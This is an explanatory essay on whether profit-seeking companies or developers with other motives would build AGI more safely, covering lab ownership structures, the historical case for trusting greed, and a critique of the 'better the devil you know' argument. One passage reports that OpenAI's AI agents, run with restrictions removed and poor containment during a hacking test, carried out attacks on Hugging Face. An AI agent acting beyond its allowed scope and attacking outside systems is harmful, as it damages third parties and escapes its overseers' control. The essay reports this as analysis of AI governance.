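# Profit and Other Motives in AGI Development: Which Is Safer, and the "Better the Devil You Know" Argument

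## Motives, incentives and legal forms of AGI developers

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Mark Gubrud coined the term in a 1997 paper to distinguish such a system from the narrow "expert systems" of the day, according to a history of the AI business that the journalist Brian Merchant wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. OpenAI defines AGI in more commercial terms, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A frontier lab is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Only a handful exist, and people who worry about AGI disagree over which kind of organisation could build it most safely.

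Suppose four holders each have a copy of the same model, which can find unknown flaws in almost any software. Because the model is the same, any difference in danger comes from the holder. A publicly traded company would probably sell access, forbid the uses most likely to lead to lawsuits, and hurry to release the next version. A charity might offer the model to hospitals first, or might leave it unused for years while its trustees argued over what to do with it. A founder committed to a cause would use it to advance that cause. A state intelligence agency would have good reason to tell nobody and to use the flaws against other states.

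Some people would prefer that a company develop AGI. They argue that someone who wants money is easier to forecast than a zealot or a patriot, and easier to restrain with fines, lawsuits and lost customers. This is the "better the devil you know" argument. Critics answer that wanting money can predictably lead to recklessness. But the phrase "a company that wants money" conflates what people want, what their situation rewards them for doing, and what the law lets their organisation do.

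### Motive, incentive and legal form

A motive is what a person wants. An incentive is what that person's situation rewards, regardless of what they want. A legal form is the set of duties and permissions in an organisation's charter and the law behind it. These determine who may take the profit, who picks the directors and whose interests the directors must serve. In the AI industry, inferring one of these three from another can lead to serious mistakes, such as assuming that nobody at a nonprofit is there for the money.

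A nonprofit may charge for its services, run a surplus and pay its staff well, but it has no owners and may not distribute the surplus as profit. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and announced that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Merchant recounts that it also planned to pay for-profit salaries to hire researchers away from firms like Google. Its backers included well-known technology investors and Amazon's cloud business. A researcher could have joined for the mission or for the salary, and nobody could tell which from the charter.

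OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the October 2025 arrangement, under which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. At that time, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft owned about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. So the Foundation and employees who own shares can both gain financially when the company sells more. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, presents this as a strength in *Built to benefit everyone*, since a more successful company leaves the nonprofit with more to spend on philanthropy.

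EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives that valuation for the end of 2025 and reports about $41 million in grants during the year. The Foundation had received its new stake only in late October, so the gap between the two figures is weak evidence about its generosity. But because the Foundation's fortune is tied to OpenAI's value, delaying a product for safety's sake could shrink it. This gives directors an incentive not to delay, even if they aren't greedy.

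SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also makes the Grok AI models. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, shows that it is an ordinary Texas corporation. But Musk used the same share offering to explain how rockets could save humanity from extinction by spreading it to other planets, and part of his pay depends on a Mars colony with at least a million inhabitants, according to the Associated Press' *A look at the SpaceX IPO by the numbers* (2026).

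Musk's SpaceX pay award consists of shares with ten votes each, and he can cast those votes even if the company never meets the award's targets (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX*). Gerut infers that Musk may value control above the money. Eric Hoffmann, a pay consultant whom Gerut interviewed, agrees about the control but also calls the targets marketing meant to drive up the share price. The contract fits both readings, and outsiders will often face the same ambiguity when they try to determine a founder's motive.

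A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance owners' returns against a stated public benefit. OpenAI Group and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are both public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets directors give up some profit for safety but doesn't specify how much, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the stock lower because of the duty.

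Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each held about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), of which the pledge would leave about $4 billion. Promising away most of this wealth is decent evidence that the founders don't care only about money, though each would still be very rich.

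*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the leases alone equal about six years of sales at that rate. Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, so the bills are not pressing yet. Still, even leaders with entirely selfless motives would soon have to find customers.

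This complicates the "better the devil you know" argument. Fines, liability and lost sales work by changing incentives, and they will also affect an idealistic developer with $417 billion in lease commitments. If the case for companies rests on how well outsiders can restrain them, part of it may apply to any developer with large financial commitments, whatever its leaders believe.

### Profit and the other motives

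The profit motive is the aim of increasing financial returns to owners, and it can be held by owners, managers or staff. The potential profit from AGI is unusually large. According to the essay Keep the Future Human, which opposes the race to build AGI, the main commercial attraction is that AGI could replace workers, whereas less capable AI would only help them. Labour costs make up a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so capturing even a fraction of them would bring in trillions.

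The profit motive makes a company's behaviour easy to predict when outsiders can already see what would be profitable, but a company can seek profit without knowing how to earn it. At a public event in 2019, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. It had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. Merchant writes that the audience laughed, but Altman was serious. Someone who knew in 2019 that OpenAI's investors wanted money could have predicted very little from that fact, and certainly not ChatGPT.

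Motives for building AGI other than profit include the wish to benefit humanity, ideology and scientific ambition. Benefiting humanity is the declared purpose of both OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes them mission-driven developers, whose declared main purpose is a public good, whatever their legal form. Ideology is a narrower motive, based on a firm view of how society or the species ought to develop, such as the belief that humans must settle other planets or that everyone should have free access to powerful software. Scientific ambition, which includes both curiosity and the desire for prestige, dominated the field until recently, but it did not make people especially careful. According to Keep the Future Human, most researchers in that period paid little attention to the dangers of AI or to its benefits.

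Another motive is personal power, and the rivalry that goes with it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Merchant treats the founding of OpenAI as in large part a business move against Google. The email supports that reading, but someone who sincerely thought Google was careless would have written the same thing, and Musk had already fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over that concern.

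The last motive is state power. Governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership, but *Keep the Future Human* contends that in private, some military and intelligence leaders care less about avoiding the risks of AGI than about getting it first. Outsiders cannot check this claim, though the fear that a rival state could gain an unbeatable advantage is easy to understand.

Real developers have a mix of these motives, and colleagues may have different ones. Researchers have surveyed the stated goals of AGI projects, but developers can easily claim goals they don't have.

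### What "safer" can mean

People who call one developer safer than another may have different disasters in mind. Some fear accidents with misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Others fear misuse, in which the AI does what a criminal or terrorist asks. Still others fear concentration of power, in which the AI works as intended for a company, founder or government that no one else can then hold in check.

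A developer's motive can reduce the risk of misuse while increasing the risk of concentrated power, or the reverse. When OpenAI began, Altman promised technology that would be "open source and usable by everyone". Giving everyone a powerful model is a fair way to avoid concentrating power, but a poor way to prevent misuse, because terrorists would have it too. An intelligence agency would presumably keep the model from criminals while giving a formidable tool to a state that already has the army and the police. A company that sells to any paying customer falls somewhere between the two, and has a reason to block misuse that could be traced to its product.

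Self-interest gives a developer more reason to prevent some dangers than others. If an AI escapes everyone's control, its developer suffers along with the rest of the world. Misuse mostly harms other people, and the developer may welcome concentrated power. A selfish developer, whether it wants money or glory, therefore has the most reason to prevent a loss of control, provided that it believes one could happen and does not think a rival will cause one anyway.

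A more radical view is that the choice of developer hardly matters for accidents. Keep the Future Human argues that no human institution could reliably control superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. If that is right, a developer's motives matter mainly before superintelligence is built, because they affect how fast the developer moves and whether it would ever agree to stop.

### Who controls the frontier labs in late 2026

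All the developers in the table are companies, although a charity controls OpenAI. Two of the four holders in the opening comparison, the plain charity and the state agency, therefore have no example among frontier developers.

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation, listed in November 2026 | A trust elects the majority; the co-founders together have 50.1% of the votes for the rest |
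| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Ordinary Texas corporation | Elon Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority of the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Its shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes |
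| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng |

AGI developers have different legal forms, but founders have a decisive say at almost all of them. This weakens the argument that listed companies can be trusted because shareholders keep them in line. Anthropic's public shareholders have a claim on its profits but very little say in how it earns them. According to the filing that Lichtenberg quotes, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that comes to a general vote.

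The co-founders' 50.1% vote comes from a single share with no claim on profits, and they keep it even if they give away nearly all their other stock. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' holding company. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, is meant to be independent and has no financial stake. Its current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, which would leave final control of Anthropic with people who work there.

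Anthropic's outside owners have mixed incentives. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock. Google, whose own lab competes with Anthropic, invested about $10 billion more at the time of the listing. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares, and Zinner notes that it also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for that equipment. Such a supplier profits when Anthropic expands, whether or not Anthropic's shares do well.

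The OpenAI Foundation holds a 26% stake in OpenAI, but its power comes from a special class of stock. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still choose the board. They also report that it has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the company's articles do not define. Aguilar and Bracy are campaigners who want regulators to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it, but their account of who controls the board matches the company's own.

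OpenAI's charity and business are less separate than they look on the chart. When the new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, so mostly the same people supervise the business and direct it. OpenAI promised that one more would leave the Group's board within a year. According to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 without settling on a date.

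SpaceX has the simplest arrangement. The Associated Press put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 82.4%, and the holders of the ten-vote shares, chiefly Musk, alone elect a majority of the board. Under the Texas rules that Gerut describes, a shareholder needs 3% of the company to bring a claim. At the projected valuation of $1.8 trillion, that stake would be worth about $54 billion.

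## The older case for trusting greed over glory and zeal

The hope that greedy people are less dangerous than ambitious or fanatical ones is more than three hundred years old. The economist Albert O. Hirschman told its history in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). The writers he studied knew of generations of war over religion and royal honour. They wanted something that would restrain kings and believers, and few of them cared much about making merchants rich. Christian theologians had long counted avarice among the deadly sins. Public Books' *B-Sides*, an essay on Hirschman's book, describes how people nevertheless came to use it against political ambition and religious fanaticism, which had done even more damage.

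### How avarice became respectable

In the fifth century Augustine condemned the lusts for money, power and sex, but he was slightly easier on the love of glory, because it had led some early Romans to restrain their other vices. Later aristocrats went much further and made the pursuit of glory the test of a great man. By the mid-seventeenth century this heroic ideal had lost its appeal. Thomas Hobbes, the Duke of La Rochefoucauld and others explained heroic deeds as vanity or self-love. This weakened the case for ranking glory above greed, though it did not make greed look any better.

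Preaching had failed to make people good, and a strong state could repress their passions safely only if its ruler had none of his own. So some philosophers proposed using one passion to restrain another. Spinoza thought that only a stronger, contrary emotion could restrain an emotion. These philosophers still had to find a passion strong enough to restrain the others but mild enough not to need restraint itself.

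The Duke of Rohan, a French Protestant general, wrote in 1638 that princes command peoples and interest commands princes. He used "interest" to mean a cool calculation of a state's advantage, as opposed to its ruler's whims. Over the next century or so, writers also applied the word to private people and narrowed it to material gain. Because the word had a good reputation in statecraft, people who would have been embarrassed to recommend greed could now do so under that name.

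### Predictability and constancy

"Interest will not lie" was an English maxim, which the journalist Marchamont Nedham used as the title of a pamphlet in 1659. A man may lie about his plans, but anyone who knows what would profit him can work out what he will probably do. This assumes that he wants more money, that outsiders can see roughly which course would bring him more, and that he is sensible enough to see it too and take it. If he wants honour or salvation instead, outsiders usually can't tell which course would serve his aim, because they don't know what he currently believes honour or God demands of him.

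Sir James Steuart, a Scottish economist who had spent years in exile for backing the Jacobite rising of 1745, argued in 1767 that if a people became entirely disinterested, "there would be no possibility of governing them". A statesman governs by rewarding some actions and penalizing others, which works on people who pursue their own interests. Public-spirited citizens would each have their own idea of what the country needed. A tax wouldn't settle their disagreements, and many of them might help to ruin the country while trying to serve it.

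Constancy is a separate advantage from predictability. Others may be able to tell what a person will do now without knowing whether he will still want the same thing next year. Anger fades and rulers tire of their favourites, but the desire for gain, in David Hume's words, "operates at all times, in all places, and upon all persons". Money can buy so many things that few people ever run out of uses for it. Moralists had always condemned the miser for being insatiable, but here it counted as an advantage, because others can always offer something to a man who never has enough.

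Both claims are weaker than they look. Hume made his remark in a 1742 essay on the arts and sciences, while explaining why the growth of commerce is easier to account for than the growth of learning. Learning depends on a few people, and he attributed what a few people do largely to chance, whereas what many people do more often has causes we can find. So Hume gave good grounds for predicting how a trading nation will behave, but much weaker ones for predicting a single merchant or firm.

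*Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman, 1982) quotes the sociologist Émile Durkheim's claim that "interest is what is least constant in the world". Durkheim thought that every harmony of interests hides a conflict that people have only postponed. His claim is compatible with Hume's because they were describing different things. A merchant may want profit all his life, while the partner who brings him profit changes from month to month. Anyone who relies on a trader's greed therefore has to keep checking which dealings are profitable for him.

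### Gentle commerce and the calm passion

Many eighteenth-century writers also believed that trade improves the people who engage in it. Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle", and the idea of *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce, became conventional wisdom. Hirschman noticed that its believers rarely explained how it worked. The most detailed account he found was in a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. A merchant lives on credit, which depends on his reputation, and a scandal could lose him his next loan. A proud man who takes up trade therefore learns to be accommodating and honest, though Ricard didn't seem to mind if some of this was pretence.

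This only works if the merchant will meet the same people again, or others who have heard from them, and if those people can take their business elsewhere. Hirschman pointed out that the economist's ideal market has no such ties, since its many anonymous buyers and sellers never need to know each other. Ricard's merchant also has no reason to be gentle to someone whose opinion cannot affect his credit.

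The other claim was that money-making is a calm passion. Hume distinguished calm passions from violent ones and insisted that calm passions can be strong. A desire that has settled into habit may cause no noticeable emotion and still overcome a fit of temper. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson had already written of a "calm desire of wealth", which would let a man spend heavily for a good bargain when a miser could not bear to. Someone in this state can wait and weigh the consequences, so the threat of a loss next year affects what he does today. A man in a rage may not look that far ahead, and a fanatic may think the loss worth it.

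Hume ranked political factions in a similar way. In a 1741 essay he called those based on interest "the most reasonable, and the most excusable". Factions based on abstract principle baffled him. He observed that two travellers going in opposite directions can pass each other if the road is wide enough, but two men with opposite religious principles find it much harder, although nothing need stop either from going his own way.

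Yet Hume did not trust greed left to itself. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he called the desire to acquire goods for ourselves and our friends "insatiable, perpetual, universal, and directly destructive of society". Without rules, this desire is so destructive because everyone has it all the time, whereas envy and revenge flare up now and then against particular people. But Hume thought greed itself gives people a reason to accept rules, once they see that they will get more by respecting each other's property than by grabbing it. Under those rules, the constancy of greed is useful.

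### How trade was supposed to restrain rulers

Montesquieu and Steuart also thought that trade could restrain kings. Montesquieu's main example was the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let a merchant move wealth across borders. Medieval kings had used torture to extort money from Jewish lenders, and he tells of one victim of King John of England who had a tooth pulled each day for seven days before he paid. A merchant with a bill of exchange could send his fortune somewhere the king could not seize it or even find it. A king who kept seizing property would therefore drive it away and end up poorer, so even a wicked king had a financial reason to stop.

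Montesquieu also expected trade to bring peace between nations, since two nations that trade come to depend on each other. But he did not think it made individuals kind. He observed that in countries where the commercial spirit rules, people charge money for even the smallest acts of humanity.

Steuart thought the complexity of a modern economy restrained rulers. He compared it to a watch, which breaks if anyone handles it roughly. A ruler who wants the revenue has to adjust it gently or leave it alone, so Steuart called the modern economy "the most effectual bridle ever was invented against the folly of despotism". Unlike Montesquieu's argument, his doesn't require that subjects can get their money out, only that the ruler understands the damage he would do. Neither argument would stop a ruler who wants glory enough to accept the economic damage.

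### Johnson, Keynes and Lewis

Samuel Johnson remarked in 1775, according to James Boswell's biography, that there are few ways in which a man can be "more innocently employed than in getting money". His friend William Strahan, a wealthy printer, agreed. Hirschman found this kind of praise somewhat condescending. People of rank had despised trade for so long that they could not imagine anything so petty doing large-scale harm. This was reasonable to believe of a shopkeeper, but by 1775 it fit the largest trading companies poorly.

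In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that it was better for a man to "tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow-citizens". He thought that people with dangerous urges might turn to cruelty or the pursuit of power if they had no chance to make money. But he granted that wealth is sometimes a means to power rather than a substitute for it. He also wanted money-making to have rules, and he thought much smaller fortunes would satisfy the same urges once people got used to them.

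Later in the same chapter, Keynes names the struggle for markets as an economic cause of war, one that probably played a leading part in the nineteenth century. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of gentle commerce. But Keynes blamed the rules more than greed, because he argued that free markets at home and the gold standard abroad left governments no way to relieve economic distress except by competing for markets.

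In his 1949 essay *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, which was about criminals rather than business, C. S. Lewis objected to replacing fixed sentences with compulsory "cures" that would last until experts declared the patient well. He suggested that it might be better to live under "robber barons than under omnipotent moral busybodies". A robber baron may tire of cruelty or decide that he has enough, but someone who torments people for their own good has a clear conscience and no reason to stop.

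Lewis's argument fits awkwardly with the case for constancy. He preferred the greedy man because he might one day be satisfied, whereas eighteenth-century writers valued him because he never would be. Nobody can count on both in the same man. Still, Lewis saw what the others mostly missed about zeal, that conscience, which normally restrains cruelty, can also drive it. But his point concerns how long the cruelty lasts, and a robber baron's victims may die before it stops.

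### Where the hope went wrong

Hirschman took these writers seriously but thought them too optimistic. *Homo Politicus* (2016) recounts that he also believed they had oversimplified psychology by reducing every motive to interest. In their own century, Adam Smith had already blurred the contrast between gain and glory by arguing that, beyond a modest level of comfort, people pursue wealth largely because others admire the rich. If so, the love of money is often a form of ambition, and nobody can rely on it to restrain ambition.

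Hirschman found a deeper flaw in Steuart's watch analogy. If nobody may disrupt the economy, the rule applies to protesters as much as to kings, and a government can defend repression as protecting the economy. Adam Ferguson, a Scottish contemporary of Steuart, feared that people with property to lose would accept a despot who promised them quiet. In 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville warned that citizens absorbed in their own fortunes would neglect public affairs, and a few ambitious men could take over. In both cases, the love of gain makes ordinary citizens calm and predictable, as its admirers had promised, but it doesn't restrain those who want power, and they meet less resistance.

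Hirschman's 1982 essay compares the gentle commerce theory with the opposite theory, that markets use up the morals they depend on. The economist Fred Hirsch had argued in 1976 that officials who manage an economy must care about the general interest, and that a system based on self-interest has no way to produce such people. Hirschman doubted that capitalism was bound to destroy itself, since reforms such as factory laws and social security had repeatedly saved it. But Hirsch's point about officials is a difficulty for anyone who plans to restrain greed by law, because somebody has to write and enforce the law for reasons other than money.

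### The East India Company

Europe's commercial expansion was often violent long before the Industrial Revolution. As Hirschman notes, the violence fell mainly on Africa, Asia and America, which may explain how so many Europeans could call commerce gentle while the slave trade was at its height. The English East India Company is a good test of the theory because it was a business that, for a time, was also a government.

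Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. In 1757 its army under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces. The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed in 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported to the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, though some later historians put the deaths far lower, at around a million. Yet net tax collections were higher in 1771 than in 1768, because officials had made sure that the revenue was "violently kept up to its former standard".

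Ricard's merchant behaves well to protect his credit, but the Company's creditors lived in London. A starving farmer in Bengal was not a customer and could not choose to pay his taxes to someone else. Nor could he use Montesquieu's bill of exchange to move his wealth out of his rulers' reach, since that wealth was land and crops. His rulers used bills of exchange to send their own fortunes home.

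Steuart's bridle should have restrained the Company better than it did, because a ruler who lives on taxes loses by ruining the taxpayers. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith explained that the Company, as a ruler, had a lasting interest in a prosperous Bengal, but its employees meant to leave within a few years with whatever they had made. Once they had gone, he wrote, they would not care if an earthquake swallowed the country. He expressly blamed their situation rather than their characters. Clive, who had accepted £234,000 from the ruler he installed after Plassey, told Parliament in 1773 that he was astonished at his "own moderation".

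Smith could explain all this by self-interest alone, so the Company's conduct was predictable in the way the tradition promised. But a prediction helps only if someone who can act on it wants to. The British government had been taking £400,000 a year from the Company since 1767, and many members of Parliament owned its stock. Parliament imposed serious regulation in 1773, after the Company ran short of money and asked for a loan.

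A defender of gentle commerce can fairly reply that Montesquieu did not have in mind a monopoly with its own army. But the love of gain did not keep the Company to ordinary trade once conquest paid better. A later episode supports the defender's case better. Richard Wellesley, the aristocrat who became the Company's governor-general in 1798, fought one expensive war after another. The directors in London, alarmed by the debts, tried to restrain him, and he left India in 1805. The directors, who wanted dividends, were more peaceable than Wellesley, who wanted glory. But they were also slow and months away by sea, and the Company kept most of what he had conquered.

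The tradition's defensible claim is therefore that someone who wants money will usually do less violence than someone who wants glory or the triumph of a creed, provided that laws protect people from theft and violence and the people at risk can actually use those laws. This does not make the pursuit of money harmless, and Hume thought it ruinous without rules. The condition plainly failed in Bengal, because the company that collected the taxes also came to control the courts.

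## The "better the devil you know" argument, premise by premise

The eighteenth-century case for greed compared merchants with kings and zealots. Its modern counterpart compares companies that want money with the other people and institutions that might build AGI. Its supporters rarely set out all the steps, but they need something like these:

1. Outsiders can forecast the conduct of profit-seekers better than that of developers with other motives.
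2. If outsiders can forecast a developer's conduct, they can restrain it in advance.
3. Society already has tested tools for restraining companies, such as liability and regulation.
4. The realistic alternatives to profit-seekers are less well known, and some of them are far worse.
5. So AGI is safer with profit-seekers.

The conclusion is a comparison, so it can be true even if profit-seeking companies are very dangerous, as the word "devil" implies. But the first four claims don't establish it. A tool for restraining companies may go unused, or a government may use it so weakly that the company stays more dangerous than an idealist would have been. The conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that somebody will restrain profit-seekers firmly enough to offset any extra danger from their greed.

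### Who has made the argument about AI

OpenAI began with the opposite idea. In an interview quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, Altman said that because OpenAI was not a for-profit company like Google, it could focus on "the actual best thing for the future of humanity" instead of enriching shareholders.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Business analyst Ben Thompson responded in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* that having to earn a return for investors "holds the more messianic impulses in check". Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI reassured some people but made Thompson nervous. Thompson may not have been the first to apply the old argument to an AGI developer, but clear earlier statements are hard to find.

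Altman's dismissal fit Thompson's argument poorly. Thompson had worried that nothing would restrain a leader with no financial stake, but directors with no duty to make money restrained Altman by firing him. Thompson noted the irony, then argued instead that a nonprofit was too unstable a partner for Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's technology into Windows and Office. This is also a claim about predictability, but from an investor's point of view. A board willing to destroy billions of dollars of value alarms a business partner, but the public may want one if the alternative is a dangerous product.

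Ben Wright of the Daily Telegraph soon repeated the argument, and Stuttaford (2023) quoted him with approval in *AI*, in National Review. Wright claimed only that "no one's come up with anything better" than greed as an organising principle, not that greed is good. In 2026, a Financial Times columnist went further in *AI companies are just companies*, predicting that whenever profit conflicts with an AI company's principles, "profit will win every time". The columnist was sure that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely wants to avoid disasters, but thought this made no difference because investors would sack a leader who struck a balance they disliked.

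These writers disagree about who should restrain AI companies. Thompson relied on shareholders and opposed calls to regulate AI. Stuttaford thought any regulation should come from outside the company, through the democratic process, though he warned that regulators have their own agendas. The columnist wanted the law to make investors pay for harm, and suggested using the law on explosives as a guide.

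Thompson's version is the weakest of these. Shareholders have good reason to stop a chief executive from spending their money on a grand vision, but much less reason to stop one from taking profitable risks with other people's lives. At Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders could outvote the other shareholders anyway. The argument is stronger when those who restrain the executive are themselves at risk, or at least answer to the people who are.

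### Can outsiders tell what the labs want?

A forecast based on the profit motive only works for a developer that has that motive. In 2026, two critics of OpenAI and Anthropic expected the companies to behave recklessly, but for opposite reasons. The Financial Times columnist blamed investors. The computer scientist Cal Newport blamed ideology, arguing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to superintelligence will care less about the damage they do along the way.

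Newport's main example was an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's experiments led to hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Newport, OpenAI had removed restrictions from its AI agents and run them with poor containment because it badly wanted to make progress on a test of hacking ability. He thought the labs would behave better if they concentrated on "useful products". His argument is close to the "better the devil you know" argument, except that he used it to criticize companies that already have investors and customers.

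But Newport conceded that OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing might have added to the pressure to do well on the test. A company that wanted only money could have run the same experiment, so the incident is weak evidence for either diagnosis. If the columnist is right, a mission-driven lab that needs investors is about as predictable as any other company, and its leaders' ideals hardly matter. But if Newport is right, a fine that would stop an ordinary company may not stop people who think they are saving the world.

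Staff also make a profit-driven company harder to predict. Nottingham estimated in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* that fewer than 100 people are skilled enough to lead research towards superintelligence, and that many of them won't just join whichever firm pays most. A company whose owners care only about money would still have to keep these people happy, perhaps by publishing research it would rather sell or by refusing a military contract. Anyone who modelled it as a pure profit-maximiser would predict those decisions wrongly. The number is only a guess, but the objection holds as long as key researchers are scarce and can work elsewhere.

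### From forecast to restraint

Predicting a company's conduct is also not enough to restrain it. Adam Smith could explain why the East India Company's employees plundered Bengal, but his explanation didn't stop them. And a prediction may be too vague to act on. A regulator who knows that a company will cut corners whenever it's profitable still has to find out where, and AI companies understand their own systems much better than regulators do.

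The third premise, about tested tools, is more promising. An April 2026 essay, *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, names lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep staff as the pressures that make companies act on safety. The essay proposes turning safety research into a business and doesn't address who should build AGI, but it relies on the same view of companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, similarly suggests that long-established property and company law may be more reliable than a new scheme designed for AGI.

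Nottingham reports the most specific proposal, which a law student made in conversation. Governments would treat AI developers as profit-maximising firms and make them buy insurance against the harm they might do to others. A government that still wanted to encourage AI could pay an open subsidy, so everyone could see what the risk and the encouragement each cost. If governments instead treat developers as public-interest bodies, a developer can plead its mission to avoid liability, and the public ends up subsidising the risk without anyone having decided to. This is a good argument against treating idealistic developers more leniently. It doesn't show that profit-seekers are safer, since a government could make a charity buy insurance too.

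A more radical objection is that the tools have only been tested on companies that need people. An ordinary company has to attract workers and customers, so it can't be entirely indifferent to how they live. In a comment under the online essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, its author pointed out that AGI could change this. If AI can do all the work, the owners may no longer need educated workers or prosperous customers to get what they want. The author added that an army or company of obedient AGIs cannot mutiny. Human employees sometimes leak documents or refuse orders, and a government trying to restrain a company depends on some of them doing so.

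This objection is weaker early on, while developers still need staff and revenue and have to obey courts. Society would therefore have to use its tools before AGI made developers independent of everyone else. If a government waited until it saw serious harm, those tools might no longer work.

### Which alternatives count

The same essay lists the kinds of creator who might imprint their values on a powerful AGI, including an authoritarian state that wants to rule everyone, a corporation whose committee writes rules mostly around its own profit, an ideologue, and a well-meaning person with blind spots. The essay counts only one case as lucky, a well-meaning person who somehow finds rules that satisfy almost everybody. On this list, the corporation looks better than the authoritarian state, but the author plainly didn't want either to create AGI.

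It is more useful to compare a profit-seeking company with whoever would take its place than with the tyrant, although its supporters tend to choose the tyrant. In late 2026 every frontier developer is a company, so if investors abandoned one profit-seeking lab, another lab would most likely benefit, perhaps one with a declared mission. The tyrant becomes relevant if the proposal is to nationalise AGI, or if a rival state is close behind and would overtake companies that slowed down. Someone who thinks a hostile government is six months behind can reasonably accept a much worse company than someone who thinks it is five years behind.

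The proverb also makes unfamiliar alternatives sound worse than they are. If people know little about how a new kind of developer would behave, it could turn out better or worse than they expect. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't support the fourth premise. There must also be some reason to think that the bad possibilities are more likely or more extreme than the good ones, or that nobody could correct a bad outcome in time.

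### Three arguments it is easy to confuse with this one

Some people prefer profit-seekers because they think profit is good. After Altman got his job back, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *OpenAI Is Now Unambiguously Profit-Driven, And That’s A Good Thing* welcomed the prospect that OpenAI would put profits ahead of "fashionable intellectual trends like AI apocalypticism". This view is a reason to leave AI companies alone, whereas the "better the devil you know" argument is a reason to regulate them, because it relies on restraint to make them safer.

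Others simply like the status quo, but Thompson wrote against the status quo of 2023, in which a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and Newport wanted the existing labs to change their aims. Familiarity with a company also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. People who had used ChatGPT every day for a year would have had little idea that OpenAI's board was about to fire its chief executive.

The last source of confusion is a dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described it in 1961 with two imaginary urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if it matches. Many people prefer the 50:50 urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No estimate of the unknown urn can justify both preferences, because red and black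 would each have to be less than 50% likely.

A player who tossed a coin to choose a colour would have a 50% chance with either urn. So avoiding the unknown urn may bring peace of mind, but it doesn't improve the odds. Likewise, preferring a profit-seeking developer only because one with unfamiliar motives makes people uneasy doesn't make them safer.

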